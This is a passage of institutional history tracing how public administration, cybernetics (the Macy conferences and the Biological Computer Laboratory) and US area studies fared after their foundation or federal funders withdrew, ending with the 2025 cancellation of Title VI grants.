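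Federal money came later still. In the late 1950s the Minnesota institute worked on a parent-education project with the Children's Bureau, the federal office for child welfare, whose chief called the results "a modest contribution". Large sums became available in the 1960s. Congress created the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development in 1962, and the government began to pay for university centres in educational research and for Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children. By 1970 federal agencies were spending about $225 million a year on educational research and development, though only part of this concerned young children. About twenty years had passed between the end of Rockefeller support and the arrival of substantial federal money, and the institutes had survived mainly because their universities kept them.

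### Public administration and the Spelman Fund

The Memorial set up the $10 million Spelman Fund on 27 December 1928, a week before the merger. SNAC's *Spelman Fund of New York*, another archival record, lists its purposes as spreading knowledge about child life, improving relations between races, and cooperating with public agencies. The Fund finished paying the Memorial's old grants for child study and race relations, then gave most of its attention to public administration.

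The Fund worked with Charles Merriam and others at the University of Chicago to create the Public Administration Clearing House, which people in the field called "1313" after its address on East Sixtieth Street. The Clearing House did research directly with government agencies and through associations of public officials, including city managers, municipal finance officers and civil service administrators. SNAC also links the Fund to the Council of State Governments and to associations for public works, planning, housing, welfare and tax officials. These organisations gave practitioners a way to compare methods and gave researchers a ready audience for their results.

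Demand for this work grew quickly after 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal expanded the federal workforce. Agencies needed to recruit staff, train them and design careers for them. In 1935 the Rockefeller Foundation gave the Spelman Fund $1 million to spend at its trustees' discretion. It added $2 million in 1938, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. With the original endowment, these grants total $13 million, or roughly $650,000 a year over the Fund's twenty years, excluding investment income. Meanwhile, anthropology was receiving the last of its shrinking payments.

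The Foundation also paid universities directly. It helped Harvard plan a graduate curriculum and organise field training, which led to the Graduate School of Public Administration. Other training programmes followed at Chicago, Cincinnati, Minnesota and Virginia. At the Civil Service Commission's request, American University in Washington developed courses for current federal employees. By the time the Spelman Fund closed, the field had schools to train students and many public employers who might hire them.

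The field of public administration continued after the Fund dissolved in 1949. The Clearing House still had staff in the early 1950s, including Laurin Henry, who worked there from 1950 to 1955, then moved to Brookings and later became a professor. Universities were also opening schools without the Fund. New York University and Syracuse University began a joint programme at Albany in 1947 to meet a need for training in public administration. It moved to the state university in 1962, according to the University at Albany's *Nelson A. Rockefeller College of Public Affairs and Policy Deans Office Records*. The Rockefeller Foundation also stayed in the field, but after the war it turned mainly to officials in poorer countries.

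### Salaries, appropriations and demand

University salaries best explain why none of these fields disappeared. The anthropology departments at Columbia, Chicago, Harvard and Sydney, like most of the child-study institutes, had members whose jobs could continue without a Rockefeller grant. A salaried psychologist could go on observing children in a campus nursery school at little cost, but a salaried anthropologist still needed new money for each long journey. The mothers' groups had hardly any university posts, and parent education faded while research on children continued.

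State appropriations may explain the pattern among the child-study institutes, but five institutes are too few to be sure. Iowa, Minnesota and Berkeley were state universities and Toronto was a provincial one, while the doubtful case, Teachers College, was private. However, the trouble at Teachers College started while it still had plenty of Rockefeller money. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first, because state appropriations paid many of the salaries at state universities. Iowa comes closest to a separate test. Its legislature had established the station before the Memorial took an interest, but in 1923 the station was still small and poorly funded. State support could keep an institute open without allowing it to do very much. Private universities could also sustain this research. Yale had opened a child development clinic in 1911 (SRCD, 2009), and the American anthropology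 departments that benefited most from Rockefeller money were all in private universities.

Outside demand better explains growth. Government agencies wanted trained administrators in the 1930s, and the Foundation responded by giving more to public administration. It saw little practical use for anthropology and stopped funding it, but anthropologists found new support when the government wanted to understand foreign regions. Demand helps a field only if the money reaches its researchers, however. Hundreds of thousands of parents were willing to pay for advice on raising children, but most of what they spent went to a magazine publisher.

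Public administration is an imperfect test of demand because the Spelman Fund had its $10 million before the Depression and the New Deal, and would probably have supported the field for many years regardless. The new schools and the later Rockefeller grants are better evidence of demand because they came after governments had begun to hire.

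## The end of the Macy conferences and the decline of cybernetics

The Rockefeller charities paid for departments, expeditions and research institutes. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for much less in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. It held ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 and published the proceedings of the last five. The American armed forces later became the main funder of the country's leading cybernetics laboratory, which opened in 1958 and closed in the mid-1970s. Cybernetics lost these two patrons about twenty years apart, and losing military funding did more visible damage.

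### The ten meetings

Kate Macy Ladd endowed the foundation in 1930 to advance medicine, so it was an unlikely funder for a subject that included steam engines and self-aiming guns. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* credits two men for the foundation's support. Lawrence Frank, formerly of the Rockefeller child-study programme, fostered the career of Frank Fremont-Smith, who headed the foundation's medical office by the 1940s.

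In May 1942 Fremont-Smith invited a small group to discuss hypnosis and conditioned reflexes. There the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth described ideas he had developed with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. The three men proposed that a machine or an animal can pursue a goal by using the result of its last action to correct the next one. Scientists could then explain purpose without supposing that a future event causes a present one. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later claimed that she was too absorbed in the meeting to notice she had broken a tooth.

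Two other guests, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, pressed Fremont-Smith for a larger conference. He arranged one in New York for March 1946, with McCulloch as chairman. The regular group began with 21 members, including Wiener, Mead and the mathematician John von Neumann. Over 40 guests joined them over the years, though most came only once. A meeting usually lasted two days, and the members spent more time on debate than on formal papers. They met twice a year until 1948 and then once a year. McCulloch explains in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* that six months was seldom long enough to collect new data.

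According to McCulloch's summary, the members defined feedback as an alteration of a system's input by its output. Feedback is negative when it reduces the output, as when a governor slows a steam engine that is running too fast. They applied the idea to reflexes, gun turrets, market fluctuations and arms races, and at one meeting they grew so tired of it that they agreed to drop it. They later concluded that the crucial quantity in a feedback loop was information rather than energy, which led them to computers, memory and language.

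The participants agreed on little else. The mathematicians and engineers repeatedly attacked the psychoanalysts for having no clear theory. Von Neumann hoped to recruit the geneticist Max Delbrück, but Delbrück came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. The group didn't call its subject cybernetics until the sixth meeting, in 1949, when Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Vienna with limited English, found the existing title too long and suggested the name of Wiener's recent book.

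The foundation supplied regular meetings and some printed volumes, but it created no professorships or laboratories in cybernetics, and no permanent society or journal to continue the discussion. A guest could learn the ideas in two days, but a graduate student had nowhere to take a degree in them. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, points out that the members were still mathematicians and psychologists when they left. None claimed to have become a "cybernetician". Their universities and hospitals continued to employ them, so nobody lost a salary when the series ended.

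The meetings are hard to treat as the start of a single field, even in retrospect. Steve Heims recalls in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) that he first tried to write their history by reviewing what each participant had contributed to his or her discipline, but he could not make the book coherent. He made progress only when he wrote about the conversations between researchers instead.

### Why the series stopped

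McCulloch called the tenth meeting "our last meeting" in remarks that look ahead to its discussions, so someone had decided to end the series before the members gathered at Princeton in April 1953. Neither McCulloch nor the society's account of the meetings, which draws mainly on Heims and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, gives a reason.

The foundation may have planned to stop after a fixed number of meetings, since ten is a round number and the members knew in advance that the tenth would be the last. But in 1946 Fremont-Smith told the first meeting that every such group was "an experiment" and that he would plan more meetings if the members were excited enough to want them. He could still have set a limit later, perhaps when the group began to meet annually. The foundation also moved from basic science towards medical education "in later years", but the society doesn't say when,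 so this change may have come too late to explain why the meetings ended.

A quarrel between Wiener and McCulloch is another possible cause. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) mentions a break between them without dating it, and refers readers to a biography of Wiener for the explanation. The break may have come before or after Wiener stopped attending. Wiener and von Neumann missed the eighth meeting, in March 1951, and the two that followed, so Wiener's departure cannot have ended the series by itself. In 1953 McCulloch said he wished Wiener were still there, and described him as happily occupied with relativity. These friendly remarks are weak evidence against a quarrel, because a chairman would probably not air one in front of guests.

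The group had lost other members too. The psychologist Kurt Lewin died in 1947. His colleague Molly Harrower resigned by 1949, after the group was hostile to a speaker she admired, and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had dropped out by 1950. McCulloch complained in 1952 that schedule conflicts kept regular members away, and that secrecy rules prevented von Neumann and one other member from presenting relevant work. The ninth meeting, where he made these complaints, still had more guests than any other, but a growing share of the people attending had missed the earlier arguments.

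Interest was fading among those who stayed. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, an assistant editor of the proceedings, found the tenth meeting so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published a full record of it. As a compromise, the editors published the papers two years later without the discussion. This dispute cannot have caused the decision to end the conferences, which came earlier, but Teuber's dissatisfaction probably began before the three-day meeting.

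The foundation most likely saw the conferences as an experiment and let them lapse after the best-known members had left and the arguments had become repetitive. This is an inference from the circumstances, since neither McCulloch nor the society reports who made the decision, whether any member asked for more meetings, or what the series had cost.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster wanted to continue the work of the Macy group. He was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, where he ran a laboratory for electron tubes, which transistors were making obsolete. He spent a sabbatical studying with McCulloch and Rosenblueth, then opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958, the same day a contract from the US Navy began. Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* follows the laboratory from its opening to its closure, relying heavily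 on von Foerster's papers and on interviews with him.

The laboratory attracted several prominent researchers. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who had written one of the field's main textbooks, held a professorship there from 1961 to 1972, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther held one from 1967. The staff organised conferences on self-organising systems and studied subjects as different as white blood cells and population growth. They also built machines that imitated perception. The best known, the Numarete, counted the objects placed in front of it. It used a network of light-sensitive cells that worked in parallel, not one step at a time like an ordinary computer.

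The laboratory had posts, which the Macy Foundation had never funded, but its training was weak. In its first decade the staff did almost no teaching. Students worked for pay on research projects and followed no set course of study. The laboratory also depended on von Foerster. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a frequent visitor, recalled that von Foerster talked to all the groups but that the groups did not always understand one another. He could not remember anything like a general meeting. Müller's citation analysis supports this description.

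Müller lists 25 grants between 1958 and 1974. Seventeen came from the armed forces, 15 of them from the Air Force and one each from the Navy and the Army. The Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation gave two each. The other four came from NASA, the federal Office of Education, the Wenner-Gren Foundation and POINT, a foundation in San Francisco. The armed forces had large budgets for basic research at the time, and Müller says the laboratory never gave them a product they used or considered valuable.

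Congress ended this arrangement, at least on paper, with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969–70, which limited military research money to projects with a direct military application. Umpleby describes the amendment as an attempt to reduce campus unrest over the Vietnam War. He and Müller both blame it for the laboratory's loss of funds, but their accounts are not independent, since Umpleby had been a student at the laboratory and Müller thanks him for pointing out the amendment.

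The list of grants suggests a slower and more complicated decline. The table counts the grants in force at the start of each year but omits dollar amounts, so it gives only a rough idea of the laboratory's income.

| 1 January | Military grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 4 | 2 |
| 1969 | 5 | 1 |
| 1970 | 2 | 1 |
| 1971 | 1 | 0 |
| 1972 | 1 | 0 |
| 1973 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 0 | 1 |

All five military grants in force at the start of 1969 expired between March and September of that year. The Air Force made two new grants in October 1969, and when those ended it made one more, which ran until September 1972. The number of military grants was already falling at about the time of the amendment, and the Air Force went on paying for nearly three years. It may have reduced its support because it anticipated the new rule, or for other reasons. The amendment is a better explanation for the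 lack of a new military grant in 1972 than for the earlier decline.

It cannot explain the loss of civilian money. The National Science Foundation's last grant to the laboratory ended in 1963, the Public Health Service's in 1966, NASA's in 1968 and the Office of Education's in 1970. None of these agencies resumed funding when the Air Force withdrew, although von Foerster tried hard to find new money.

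Von Foerster's main proposal was for a database that ordinary people could question in everyday language from terminals near their homes. The Air Force supported work on it from 1970 to 1972, but other reviewers were unconvinced. A specialist in the physiology of perception thought the proposed machines could not cope with what was already known about human perception. A computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a third reviewer, apparently a social scientist, doubted that the project would be socially useful. In 1972 a reviewer who seemed to know the artificial intelligence researchers at MIT found a related proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Von Foerster still believed decades later that his group would have succeeded. The reviewers may have been right about the technology of 1972, but each also judged the work by the standards of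 a different discipline, and the laboratory had no discipline of its own where an agency could find a sympathetic reviewer.

Relations with the university had also deteriorated. From the late 1960s, von Foerster and his colleagues taught unconventional courses in which the students produced a joint publication. One such publication, *The Whole University Catalogue*, mentioned drugs and contained what critics called obscenities. Parents' groups protested, and von Foerster had to defend himself at a hearing. Müller does not say whether this dispute affected the laboratory's budget. The university had let von Foerster run the laboratory as he liked while others paid for it, and Müller records no offer from the university to take over the cost.

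The last grant came from POINT, which paid for a course and a book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* in 1973 and 1974. Von Foerster asked to retire in June 1974, when he saw no hope of further money. The laboratory closed two years later, before some of its doctoral students had finished their degrees. Iowa and Minnesota had kept their child-study institutes after Rockefeller support ended, but Illinois was also a state university, so state funding alone was not enough to protect a specialised laboratory.

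### The American Society for Cybernetics

The United States had no national cybernetics society until 1964, eleven years after the Macy conferences ended. Fear of the Soviet Union did more to create it than loyalty to the Macy group did. Soviet planners hoped cybernetics would help them run a centrally planned economy, and their government funded it generously. Some officials in Washington began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". Members of a Washington lunch club, including employees of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM, founded the American Society for Cybernetics, and the National Science Foundation helped it start a journal.

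The society could not provide a stable home for the field. According to Umpleby, who later became its president, it lost control of the journal in a dispute with the publisher in the early 1970s and held no meetings in the second half of the decade. A rival association operated from Philadelphia for a few years before the two groups reunited, but the society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 they chose to concentrate on "second-order" cybernetics, which studies the observer as part of the system observed, and membership fell to about 100.

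Researchers also had trouble keeping a cheap substitute for meetings. In the late 1970s the National Science Foundation paid for cyberneticians and systems scientists to exchange messages over an early computer network. The users liked it, but when the grant ended after three years, their universities would not pay the long-distance telephone charges.

The name has never quite disappeared. *Awakening Cybernetics*, on the website of 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science, describes a series of "#NewMacy" meetings modelled on the original conferences. At the first, in September 2020, participants asked why cybernetics could not tame pandemics.

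### Where the people and problems went

Artificial intelligence became the most successful of the neighbouring fields. According to Umpleby, researchers who wanted to understand the brain split from those who wanted to write useful programs at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and the two groups had little to do with each other afterwards. Von Foerster's laboratory promoted a rival label, "bionics", for analysing biological processes and reproducing them on computers. The label attracted attention in the early 1960s, but Müller accepts that "artificial intelligence" proved the more successful name for a research programme.

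Electrical engineers continued Wiener's work on control, from thermostats to automated assembly lines. They already had departments, employers and a large professional association, which still includes a society for "Systems, Man, and Cybernetics". An engineer could therefore spend a whole career on cybernetic problems without needing a separate field.

The social and philosophical side of cybernetics spread by a less likely route. After moving to California, von Foerster lectured regularly at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto. Family therapists there took up his ideas about the observer, and management consultants later did the same. In Germany, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann made several of these ideas central to his theory of social systems in the 1980s. Von Foerster gained a broad new readership in German while his old laboratory was being forgotten at the University of Illinois,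 where one interviewer reported that nobody remembered it ten years after it closed.

### Two verdicts on cybernetics

The first verdict is that cybernetics failed as a field, and the evidence is mainly institutional. American universities set up a few programmes, but most closed when their founders retired or died, and the society stayed small. Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences from the beginning, told the society's first conference in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby suspects that it "never came together", because researchers stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. Whitaker reaches a similar conclusion about the Macy conferences. Both men belonged to the society and had reason to prefer a happier story, which makes their judgement more credible.

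This verdict may still be too harsh on the years immediately after 1953. In *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, the University of Illinois Archives describes a network of researchers that lasted for three decades after the conferences, based mainly at von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois and MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. Its members kept in touch through letters, publications and visits. The Illinois laboratory's list of publications includes just over a hundred authors. Measured by people and output, cybernetics did reasonably well until about 1970.

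The second verdict is that the ideas succeeded elsewhere. The evidence traces who borrowed from whom, and it is strong for particular cases, such as Luhmann's use of von Foerster. Broader claims are harder to accept. Umpleby counts computer science and artificial intelligence as descendants of the "original group of cyberneticians", in which he includes the British mathematician Alan Turing. But Turing is not on the society's lists of Macy conference attendees. Electrical engineers had been analysing feedback for a couple of decades before the first meeting. In 1943, McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had already published their mathematical model of nerve cells, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow their paper on the concept of purpose. These ideas might well have spread without Macy money.

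Some later researchers also seem to have worked out similar ideas for themselves. Umpleby complains that writers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, rarely refer to earlier work in cybernetics. He attributes this to the lack of university programmes teaching it. If he is right, the field's institutional weakness also slowed the development of its ideas, because newcomers had to rediscover what earlier researchers already knew.

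The two verdicts are compatible because the first is about posts, training and the name "cybernetics", while the second is about concepts. Neither is enough to show what the Macy Foundation achieved, let alone what was lost because it withdrew.

### How much the foundation's exit explains

The end of the Macy series probably explains only a small part of the decline of cybernetics. The field's leading American laboratory opened almost five years later and was most active in the 1960s. The conference group had also begun to break up while the foundation was still funding it, so a few more years of meetings might not have held it together.

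The strongest reason to think the end of the conferences had a larger effect is that, from 1953 to 1958, researchers had no regular meeting that brought mathematicians, physiologists and social scientists together. The split with artificial intelligence happened midway through that period, and continued meetings might have kept the two sides talking. But they disagreed about what they wanted from the work, and Wiener and von Neumann had stopped coming while the foundation was still inviting them.

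The loss of military money explains much more about the laboratory. It closed within four years of its last Air Force grant, and von Foerster retired because he could not replace the funding. However, that loss does not explain why the laboratory had so few other sources of support. The Mansfield Amendment applied to every subject the armed forces funded, but electrical engineers still had departments, undergraduates and industrial employers when their military grants shrank, while cyberneticians had relied mostly on grants.

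What the Macy Foundation chose to fund may therefore have mattered more than when it stopped. A doctoral programme or a few endowed professorships would have given cybernetics some people whose jobs did not depend on the next grant. Either would also have cost far more than an annual meeting in a hotel, and might have failed anyway, because the members agreed so little about what students of cybernetics should learn. The foundation was a medical charity running an experiment in conversation, and had no obvious reason to try it. The armed forces had more money and supported the laboratory for over a decade, but they too paid for projects and left the university to decide whether cybernetics should have a permanent place.

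## The Ford Foundation's retreat from area studies and the federal takeover

Area studies had better prospects than cybernetics because its patrons worked through strong universities and the government wanted its graduates. The government was also already funding some of its centres when the Ford Foundation, the field's largest private patron, began to withdraw in the mid-1960s. The field survived the loss of Ford's support but came to depend on Title VI, the federal programme for language and area centres. In 2025 the Education Department cancelled all of the programme's current grants.

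### Ford's fellowships and university grants

The Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation started area studies by paying universities to open centres. During the Second World War, the US Army had used universities to train regional specialists quickly, and Rockefeller's officers wanted to continue that work in peacetime. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the officers looked for scholars who knew both an academic discipline and a region, which was then uncommon. They worried that students would otherwise collect scattered facts about a country without mastering anything.

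Ford joined in the early 1950s and first addressed the shortage of specialists. Over two and a half decades it gave $35 million in fellowships to students and established scholars, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors. As the number of specialists grew, Ford also began to fund institutions. From 1960 it granted $15 million for work on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. In 1961 it allocated another $21 million to build programmes at Indiana, Northwestern, Michigan, Notre Dame, Yale, Princeton, Washington and other universities. A university opening a centre that year could therefore hire people Ford had already helped to train.

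These three sums come to $71 million, but the whole programme probably cost much more. The New York Times' *Area Studies* (1977) reports that the centres received over a quarter of a billion dollars from private sources. The article gives this figure alongside the federal budget for 1967 of $15.8 million, but it is more likely a running total since the 1950s, because private donors can hardly have given so much in one year. Most of it probably came from Ford, since Rockefeller had spent only about $8 million by 1954 and Ford worked on a larger scale in the 1960s.

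Neither account breaks down Ford's giving by year. The fellowships averaged $1.4 million a year, and the university grants averaged $18 million a year in 1960 and 1961, although the universities presumably took much longer to spend them. Without similar figures for the years after 1966, it is clearer that Ford cut back than by how much. The retreat was probably gradual. If the fellowships began in the early 1950s and continued for 25 years, Ford was still supporting individual scholars well into the 1970s, after its large university grants had ended.

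### Why Ford withdrew

The usual explanation is that Ford's officers expected Washington to take over. They had some reason to, because Congress had created Title VI as part of the National Defense Education Act of 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Under it, the government paid up to half the cost of university centres for languages that Americans had little chance to study, and paid stipends to students who agreed to be available for teaching or public service.

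Title VI was a minor part of a law mainly concerned with science. According to the National Academies' *Legislative History*, only two outside groups supported its language provisions, the Modern Language Association and the American Council of Learned Societies. Congress intended the whole law to be temporary and authorised it for four years. William Dawson, a congressman from Utah, doubted it would be, saying "there is nothing so permanent as a temporary Government agency". Congress did extend the programme repeatedly during the 1960s.

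President Lyndon Johnson then proposed a more ambitious law, the International Education Act. His secretary of health, education and welfare, John Gardner, told Congress that international education was a permanent national interest, which made it more than a response to a Soviet satellite. The act, which Johnson signed in October 1966, authorised grants for graduate centres and for undergraduate teaching in international studies. It also amended Title VI so that the government could pay more than half of a centre's costs. The Ford Foundation had been paying universities to build such programmes since 1960, and the act looked like an ideal chance to hand that funding over to the government.

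But the Act only authorised spending, and Congress never appropriated any money for it. Johnson was preoccupied with the war in Vietnam, and his administration had given the bill's managers in the House little help. Members of Congress were tired of new presidential programmes, and Senator Strom Thurmond questioned the wisdom of starting another domestic one during a war. Theodore Vestal, a historian of the Act whom the National Academies cite, also blames the universities' lack of political influence.

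Ford's own priorities changed at about the same time. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, became the foundation's president in 1966 and put more of its money into civil rights and the problems of American cities. He had been a dean at Harvard in the 1950s and knew area studies well, so he is unlikely to have neglected it out of ignorance.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the new law and the new president arrived in the same year. If Ford had left mainly because it expected federal money to replace its own, it might have returned once Congress refused to pay, as the Rockefeller Foundation returned to Chicago's school of social work in the 1930s. There is little sign that Ford returned on the scale of 1961. The New York Times found that when the government lost interest in a region in the 1970s, other supporters did too.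 Foundation support for the field had fallen substantially by the end of the 1990s, according to the National Academies' *Title VI and Fulbright-Hays Implementation*. The Act may explain when Ford left, but the foundation's new priorities probably did more to keep it away.

### What Title VI replaced

Title VI was already eight years old in 1966, so area studies had a successor funder in place before its main private funder left. *Sources and data for “Crippling International Education”* (Kurzman 2013) compiles Title VI spending on centres from government reports and earlier surveys. The table gives selected years and converts Ford's grants with the same federal price index. It leaves out fellowships, which both funders also provided.

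| Year | Money for university programmes | Current dollars (millions) | 2013 dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Ford grants | 15.0 | 135 |
| 1961 | Ford grants | 21.0 | 193 |
| 1960 | Title VI centres | 1.6 | 14 |
| 1961 | Title VI centres | 1.9 | 17 |
| 1963 | Title VI centres | 2.5 | 22 |
| 1969 | Title VI centres | 6.4 | 49 |
| 1971 | Title VI centres | 3.3 | 22 |
| 1976 | Title VI centres | 7.2 | 34 |
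| 1980 | Title VI centres | 8.0 | 27 |
| 1991–93 (yearly average) | Title VI centres | 16.6 | 31 |
| 2003 | Title VI centres | 30.0 | 42 |
| 2010 | Title VI centres | 34.0 | 37 |
| 2011 | Title VI centres | 18.0 | 19 |
| 2013 | Title VI centres | 17.3 | 17 |

In 2013 dollars, Ford's two rounds of grants were worth about $328 million, about four and a half times what Title VI paid all centres from 1960 to 1963. Ford's grants covered several years, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. But even if the universities spread the original $36 million evenly over ten years, they had $3.6 million a year, more than the federal government gave the centres in any year up to 1963. Federal spending on centres reached $6.4 million in 1969. By then, Title VI was probably providing at least as much per year as Ford's university grants had.

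Federal money did not replace everything Ford had paid for. Title VI stipends were for people learning languages, whereas Ford had also supported established scholars. A separate federal programme, Fulbright-Hays, paid for some professors and doctoral students to do research abroad, but it was always much smaller than Title VI. Federal money also came with more conditions. At first a centre could not use it for French or Spanish, because universities already taught those languages adequately. Undergraduate programmes received no grants until 1972.

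The universities had to pay a large share themselves. Ruther (1994), in *The role of federal programs in internationalizing the U.S. higher education system*, examined which of 506 institutions and consortia took part in Title VI and in a similar foreign aid programme between 1969 and 1988. She concluded that federal money had been important but not dominant, and that universities' capacity for international work depended mainly on the institutions themselves. The two programmes also did more for large research universities than for other colleges. A small federal grant was more useful to a university with a strong history department and a good library than to a poorer college, which had much less to add to it.

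### The attempt to end Title VI

The new patron, the federal government, proved unreliable almost immediately. After Richard Nixon became president in 1969, his administration tried to eliminate Title VI. University representatives lobbied to keep it, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard professor, intervened on its behalf. Congress extended the programme again in 1972.

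The universities' representatives had also changed their argument. They now told Congress that the centres were a national resource that helped other colleges and the general public as well as their own students. This argument helped to save the programme, but it later led the government to expect extra work from the centres, such as training schoolteachers and advising businesses and journalists.

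Title VI survived with much less money. Federal spending on centres fell by almost half between 1969 and 1971, or by 55 per cent after inflation. The New York Times reports a steeper fall for the whole programme, from $15 million in 1969 to $4 million in 1973. The $4 million may leave out fellowships, since Kurzman's totals suggest that centres alone received about $5 million a year in the mid-1970s. Even so, the number of centres with federal money clearly dropped. It had grown from 19 in 1959 to a peak of 106 in 1967, but the government made only 50 grants in 1973.

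Southeast Asian studies suffered most. In 1972, while American troops were still in Vietnam, 16 of 104 federal grants went to centres for the region. By 1977 the figure was 3 of 85, and only Cornell still had a major federally supported centre for it. Interest in Latin America, Africa and Russia also declined. The New York Times reports that university language enrolments had fallen by 30 per cent since 1968, so student demand was shrinking along with funding. Some foreign governments had also stopped admitting American researchers.

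The effects were visible in Washington, where Congress apparently found only two academics who could give credible testimony on Angola in 1975. George Kennan, a diplomat and historian of Soviet Russia, told the newspaper that training specialists required a long commitment and could not be done "in fits and starts". He wondered whether the burst of spending after Sputnik had done more harm than good.

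Title VI slowly recovered. In 1980 Congress moved it permanently into the Higher Education Act and added economic competitiveness to its purposes, so the programme no longer depended entirely on fear of the Soviet Union. When the Cold War ended, Congress changed the programme only modestly, and spending on centres continued to rise. Russian studies fared worse, although it also had a separate federal programme, Title VIII. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government urgently needed speakers of languages such as Urdu and Farsi, and by 2003 spending on centres, adjusted for inflation, was higher than at any time since the Nixon cuts.

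### Centres, fellowships and permanent posts

Most area centres outlasted their original patrons' funding. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that most of the programmes the foundations started are still intact. It is a departing funder's own archive, and a centre can be intact with far fewer staff, but federal figures also suggest that most centres survived. Washington supported 120 centres in 2003 and 124 in 2006, more than at their 1960s peak.

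The average federal grant to a centre stayed roughly constant after inflation between 1980 and 2006, but the government added duties such as teacher training and data collection. In 2006 the average was about $231,000, which would have paid for a few staff but not a faculty. Total funding for Title VI was about the same as in its best years, but it now had to cover nine programmes, up from three.

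The average academic-year fellowship lost nearly half its value between 1981 and 2006, falling from $50,827 to $27,000 in 2006 dollars adjusted for college tuition inflation. Tuition rose faster than most prices, so this overstates the loss to a student's living standard. But universities had to find a growing share of the tuition from other sources.

Tenured professors were the safest, because academic departments hire them and centres generally do not. A centre for Southeast Asia might bring together a historian, an economist and a specialist in Buddhism, each with a permanent post in a different department. If the centre's grant ends, they lose research money, visiting speakers and perhaps the colleague who taught Vietnamese, but the university still pays their salaries. They also still have ordinary courses to teach, unlike most cyberneticians at the Biological Computer Laboratory.

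The same arrangement makes area studies vulnerable in the long run. Departments reward specialised work within the discipline, so young professors who spend time at an area centre may hurt their chances of promotion. By the 1970s, some university officials were reluctant to spend their universities' own money on area specialists, and after the Cold War some social scientists openly opposed hiring them because they doubted the field's rigour. As with demographers, a department need not replace an area specialist who retires.

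Language teachers have had much less protection. Professors in language departments mostly won tenure for their work on literature, and they often left language teaching to instructors on temporary contracts. These instructors are essential to area studies, since a student can't do fieldwork in Burma without some Burmese, but a university can dismiss them soon after a grant ends. Neither the National Academies nor Ruther counts how many tenured posts disappeared after Ford left, so the claim that tenured posts lasted is based more on how universities employ people than on a count of the posts.

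### The 2011 cut

Congress cut spending on area centres by 47 per cent, from $34.0 million in 2010 to $18.0 million in 2011. After inflation, this was less than the centres received in 1971, when the Nixon administration was trying to end the programme. An automatic budget cut in 2013 reduced funding slightly further. By then many centres had received federal grants for decades, and no foundation was ready to replace the lost $16 million.

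A federal patron can therefore leave as abruptly as a private one, even though Congress votes on its money publicly every year. The public vote also gives universities a chance to object. Lobbying worked in 1972 and seems to have worked again, to some extent, after 2011. By 2025 the two main Title VI programmes, one for centres and one for fellowships, were together worth about $60 million a year. Over $30 million of that was for fellowships, which would leave less than $30 million for centres.

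### The cancelled grants of 2025

In the spring of 2025 the Education Department disbanded its office for international and foreign language education as part of wider layoffs. Seven of those laid off had administered Title VI, and the department gave their work to four employees elsewhere who already had full workloads. *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó 2026) describes these events and the centres' response. Magdó is associate director of a centre at the University of Pittsburgh and a board member of the national council that represents the centres, so she knows the programme well but has an interest in restoring it.

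That September the department sent all 228 Title VI grantees the same notice ending their current grants. The department called the work "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", without citing a failure by any particular grantee, and transferred the money to historically Black colleges and tribal institutions. Congress had made this easier by passing a budget for the year that did not specify how the department should spend its international education funds.

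The grantees could ask the department to reconsider. The national council surveyed the 124 grantees in the two main programmes, and about 90 per cent replied. Eighty confirmed that they had filed requests, many of which cited performance reports that the department already held. The department rejected all the requests by 30 September in identical letters. It had already said that the money was committed elsewhere, so even a successful request would have brought no money. Magdó thinks the requests were still useful as a record of what the programmes had achieved.

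Students lost the most money at once. The cancellation ended fellowships for around 1,900 of them, who had planned to study more than 100 languages in total. Many centres combined leftover funds with emergency money from their universities, but not every university could afford to help. Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026) describes a graduate student at Indiana University who learned a few weeks into the academic year that his fellowship was gone. He took out loans for the autumn, and the university later found money for the spring.

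Staff on grant money and short contracts lost their jobs first. Some universities froze or ended posts for language teachers without tenure. Several centres gave layoff notices to the coordinators of their fellowships and their work with schools. Other centres had no operating budget for the year. Magdó does not report that any tenured professor lost a job, but the University of Texas at Austin merged several language departments, which may reduce later appointments.

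The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill went further and announced that it would close all six of its area centres. Students, schools, prisons and foreign universities protested. University leaders received over 400 pages of letters and then agreed to revise the decision. The centres had built this support largely through the public work that Title VI required of them, which had also stretched their budgets.

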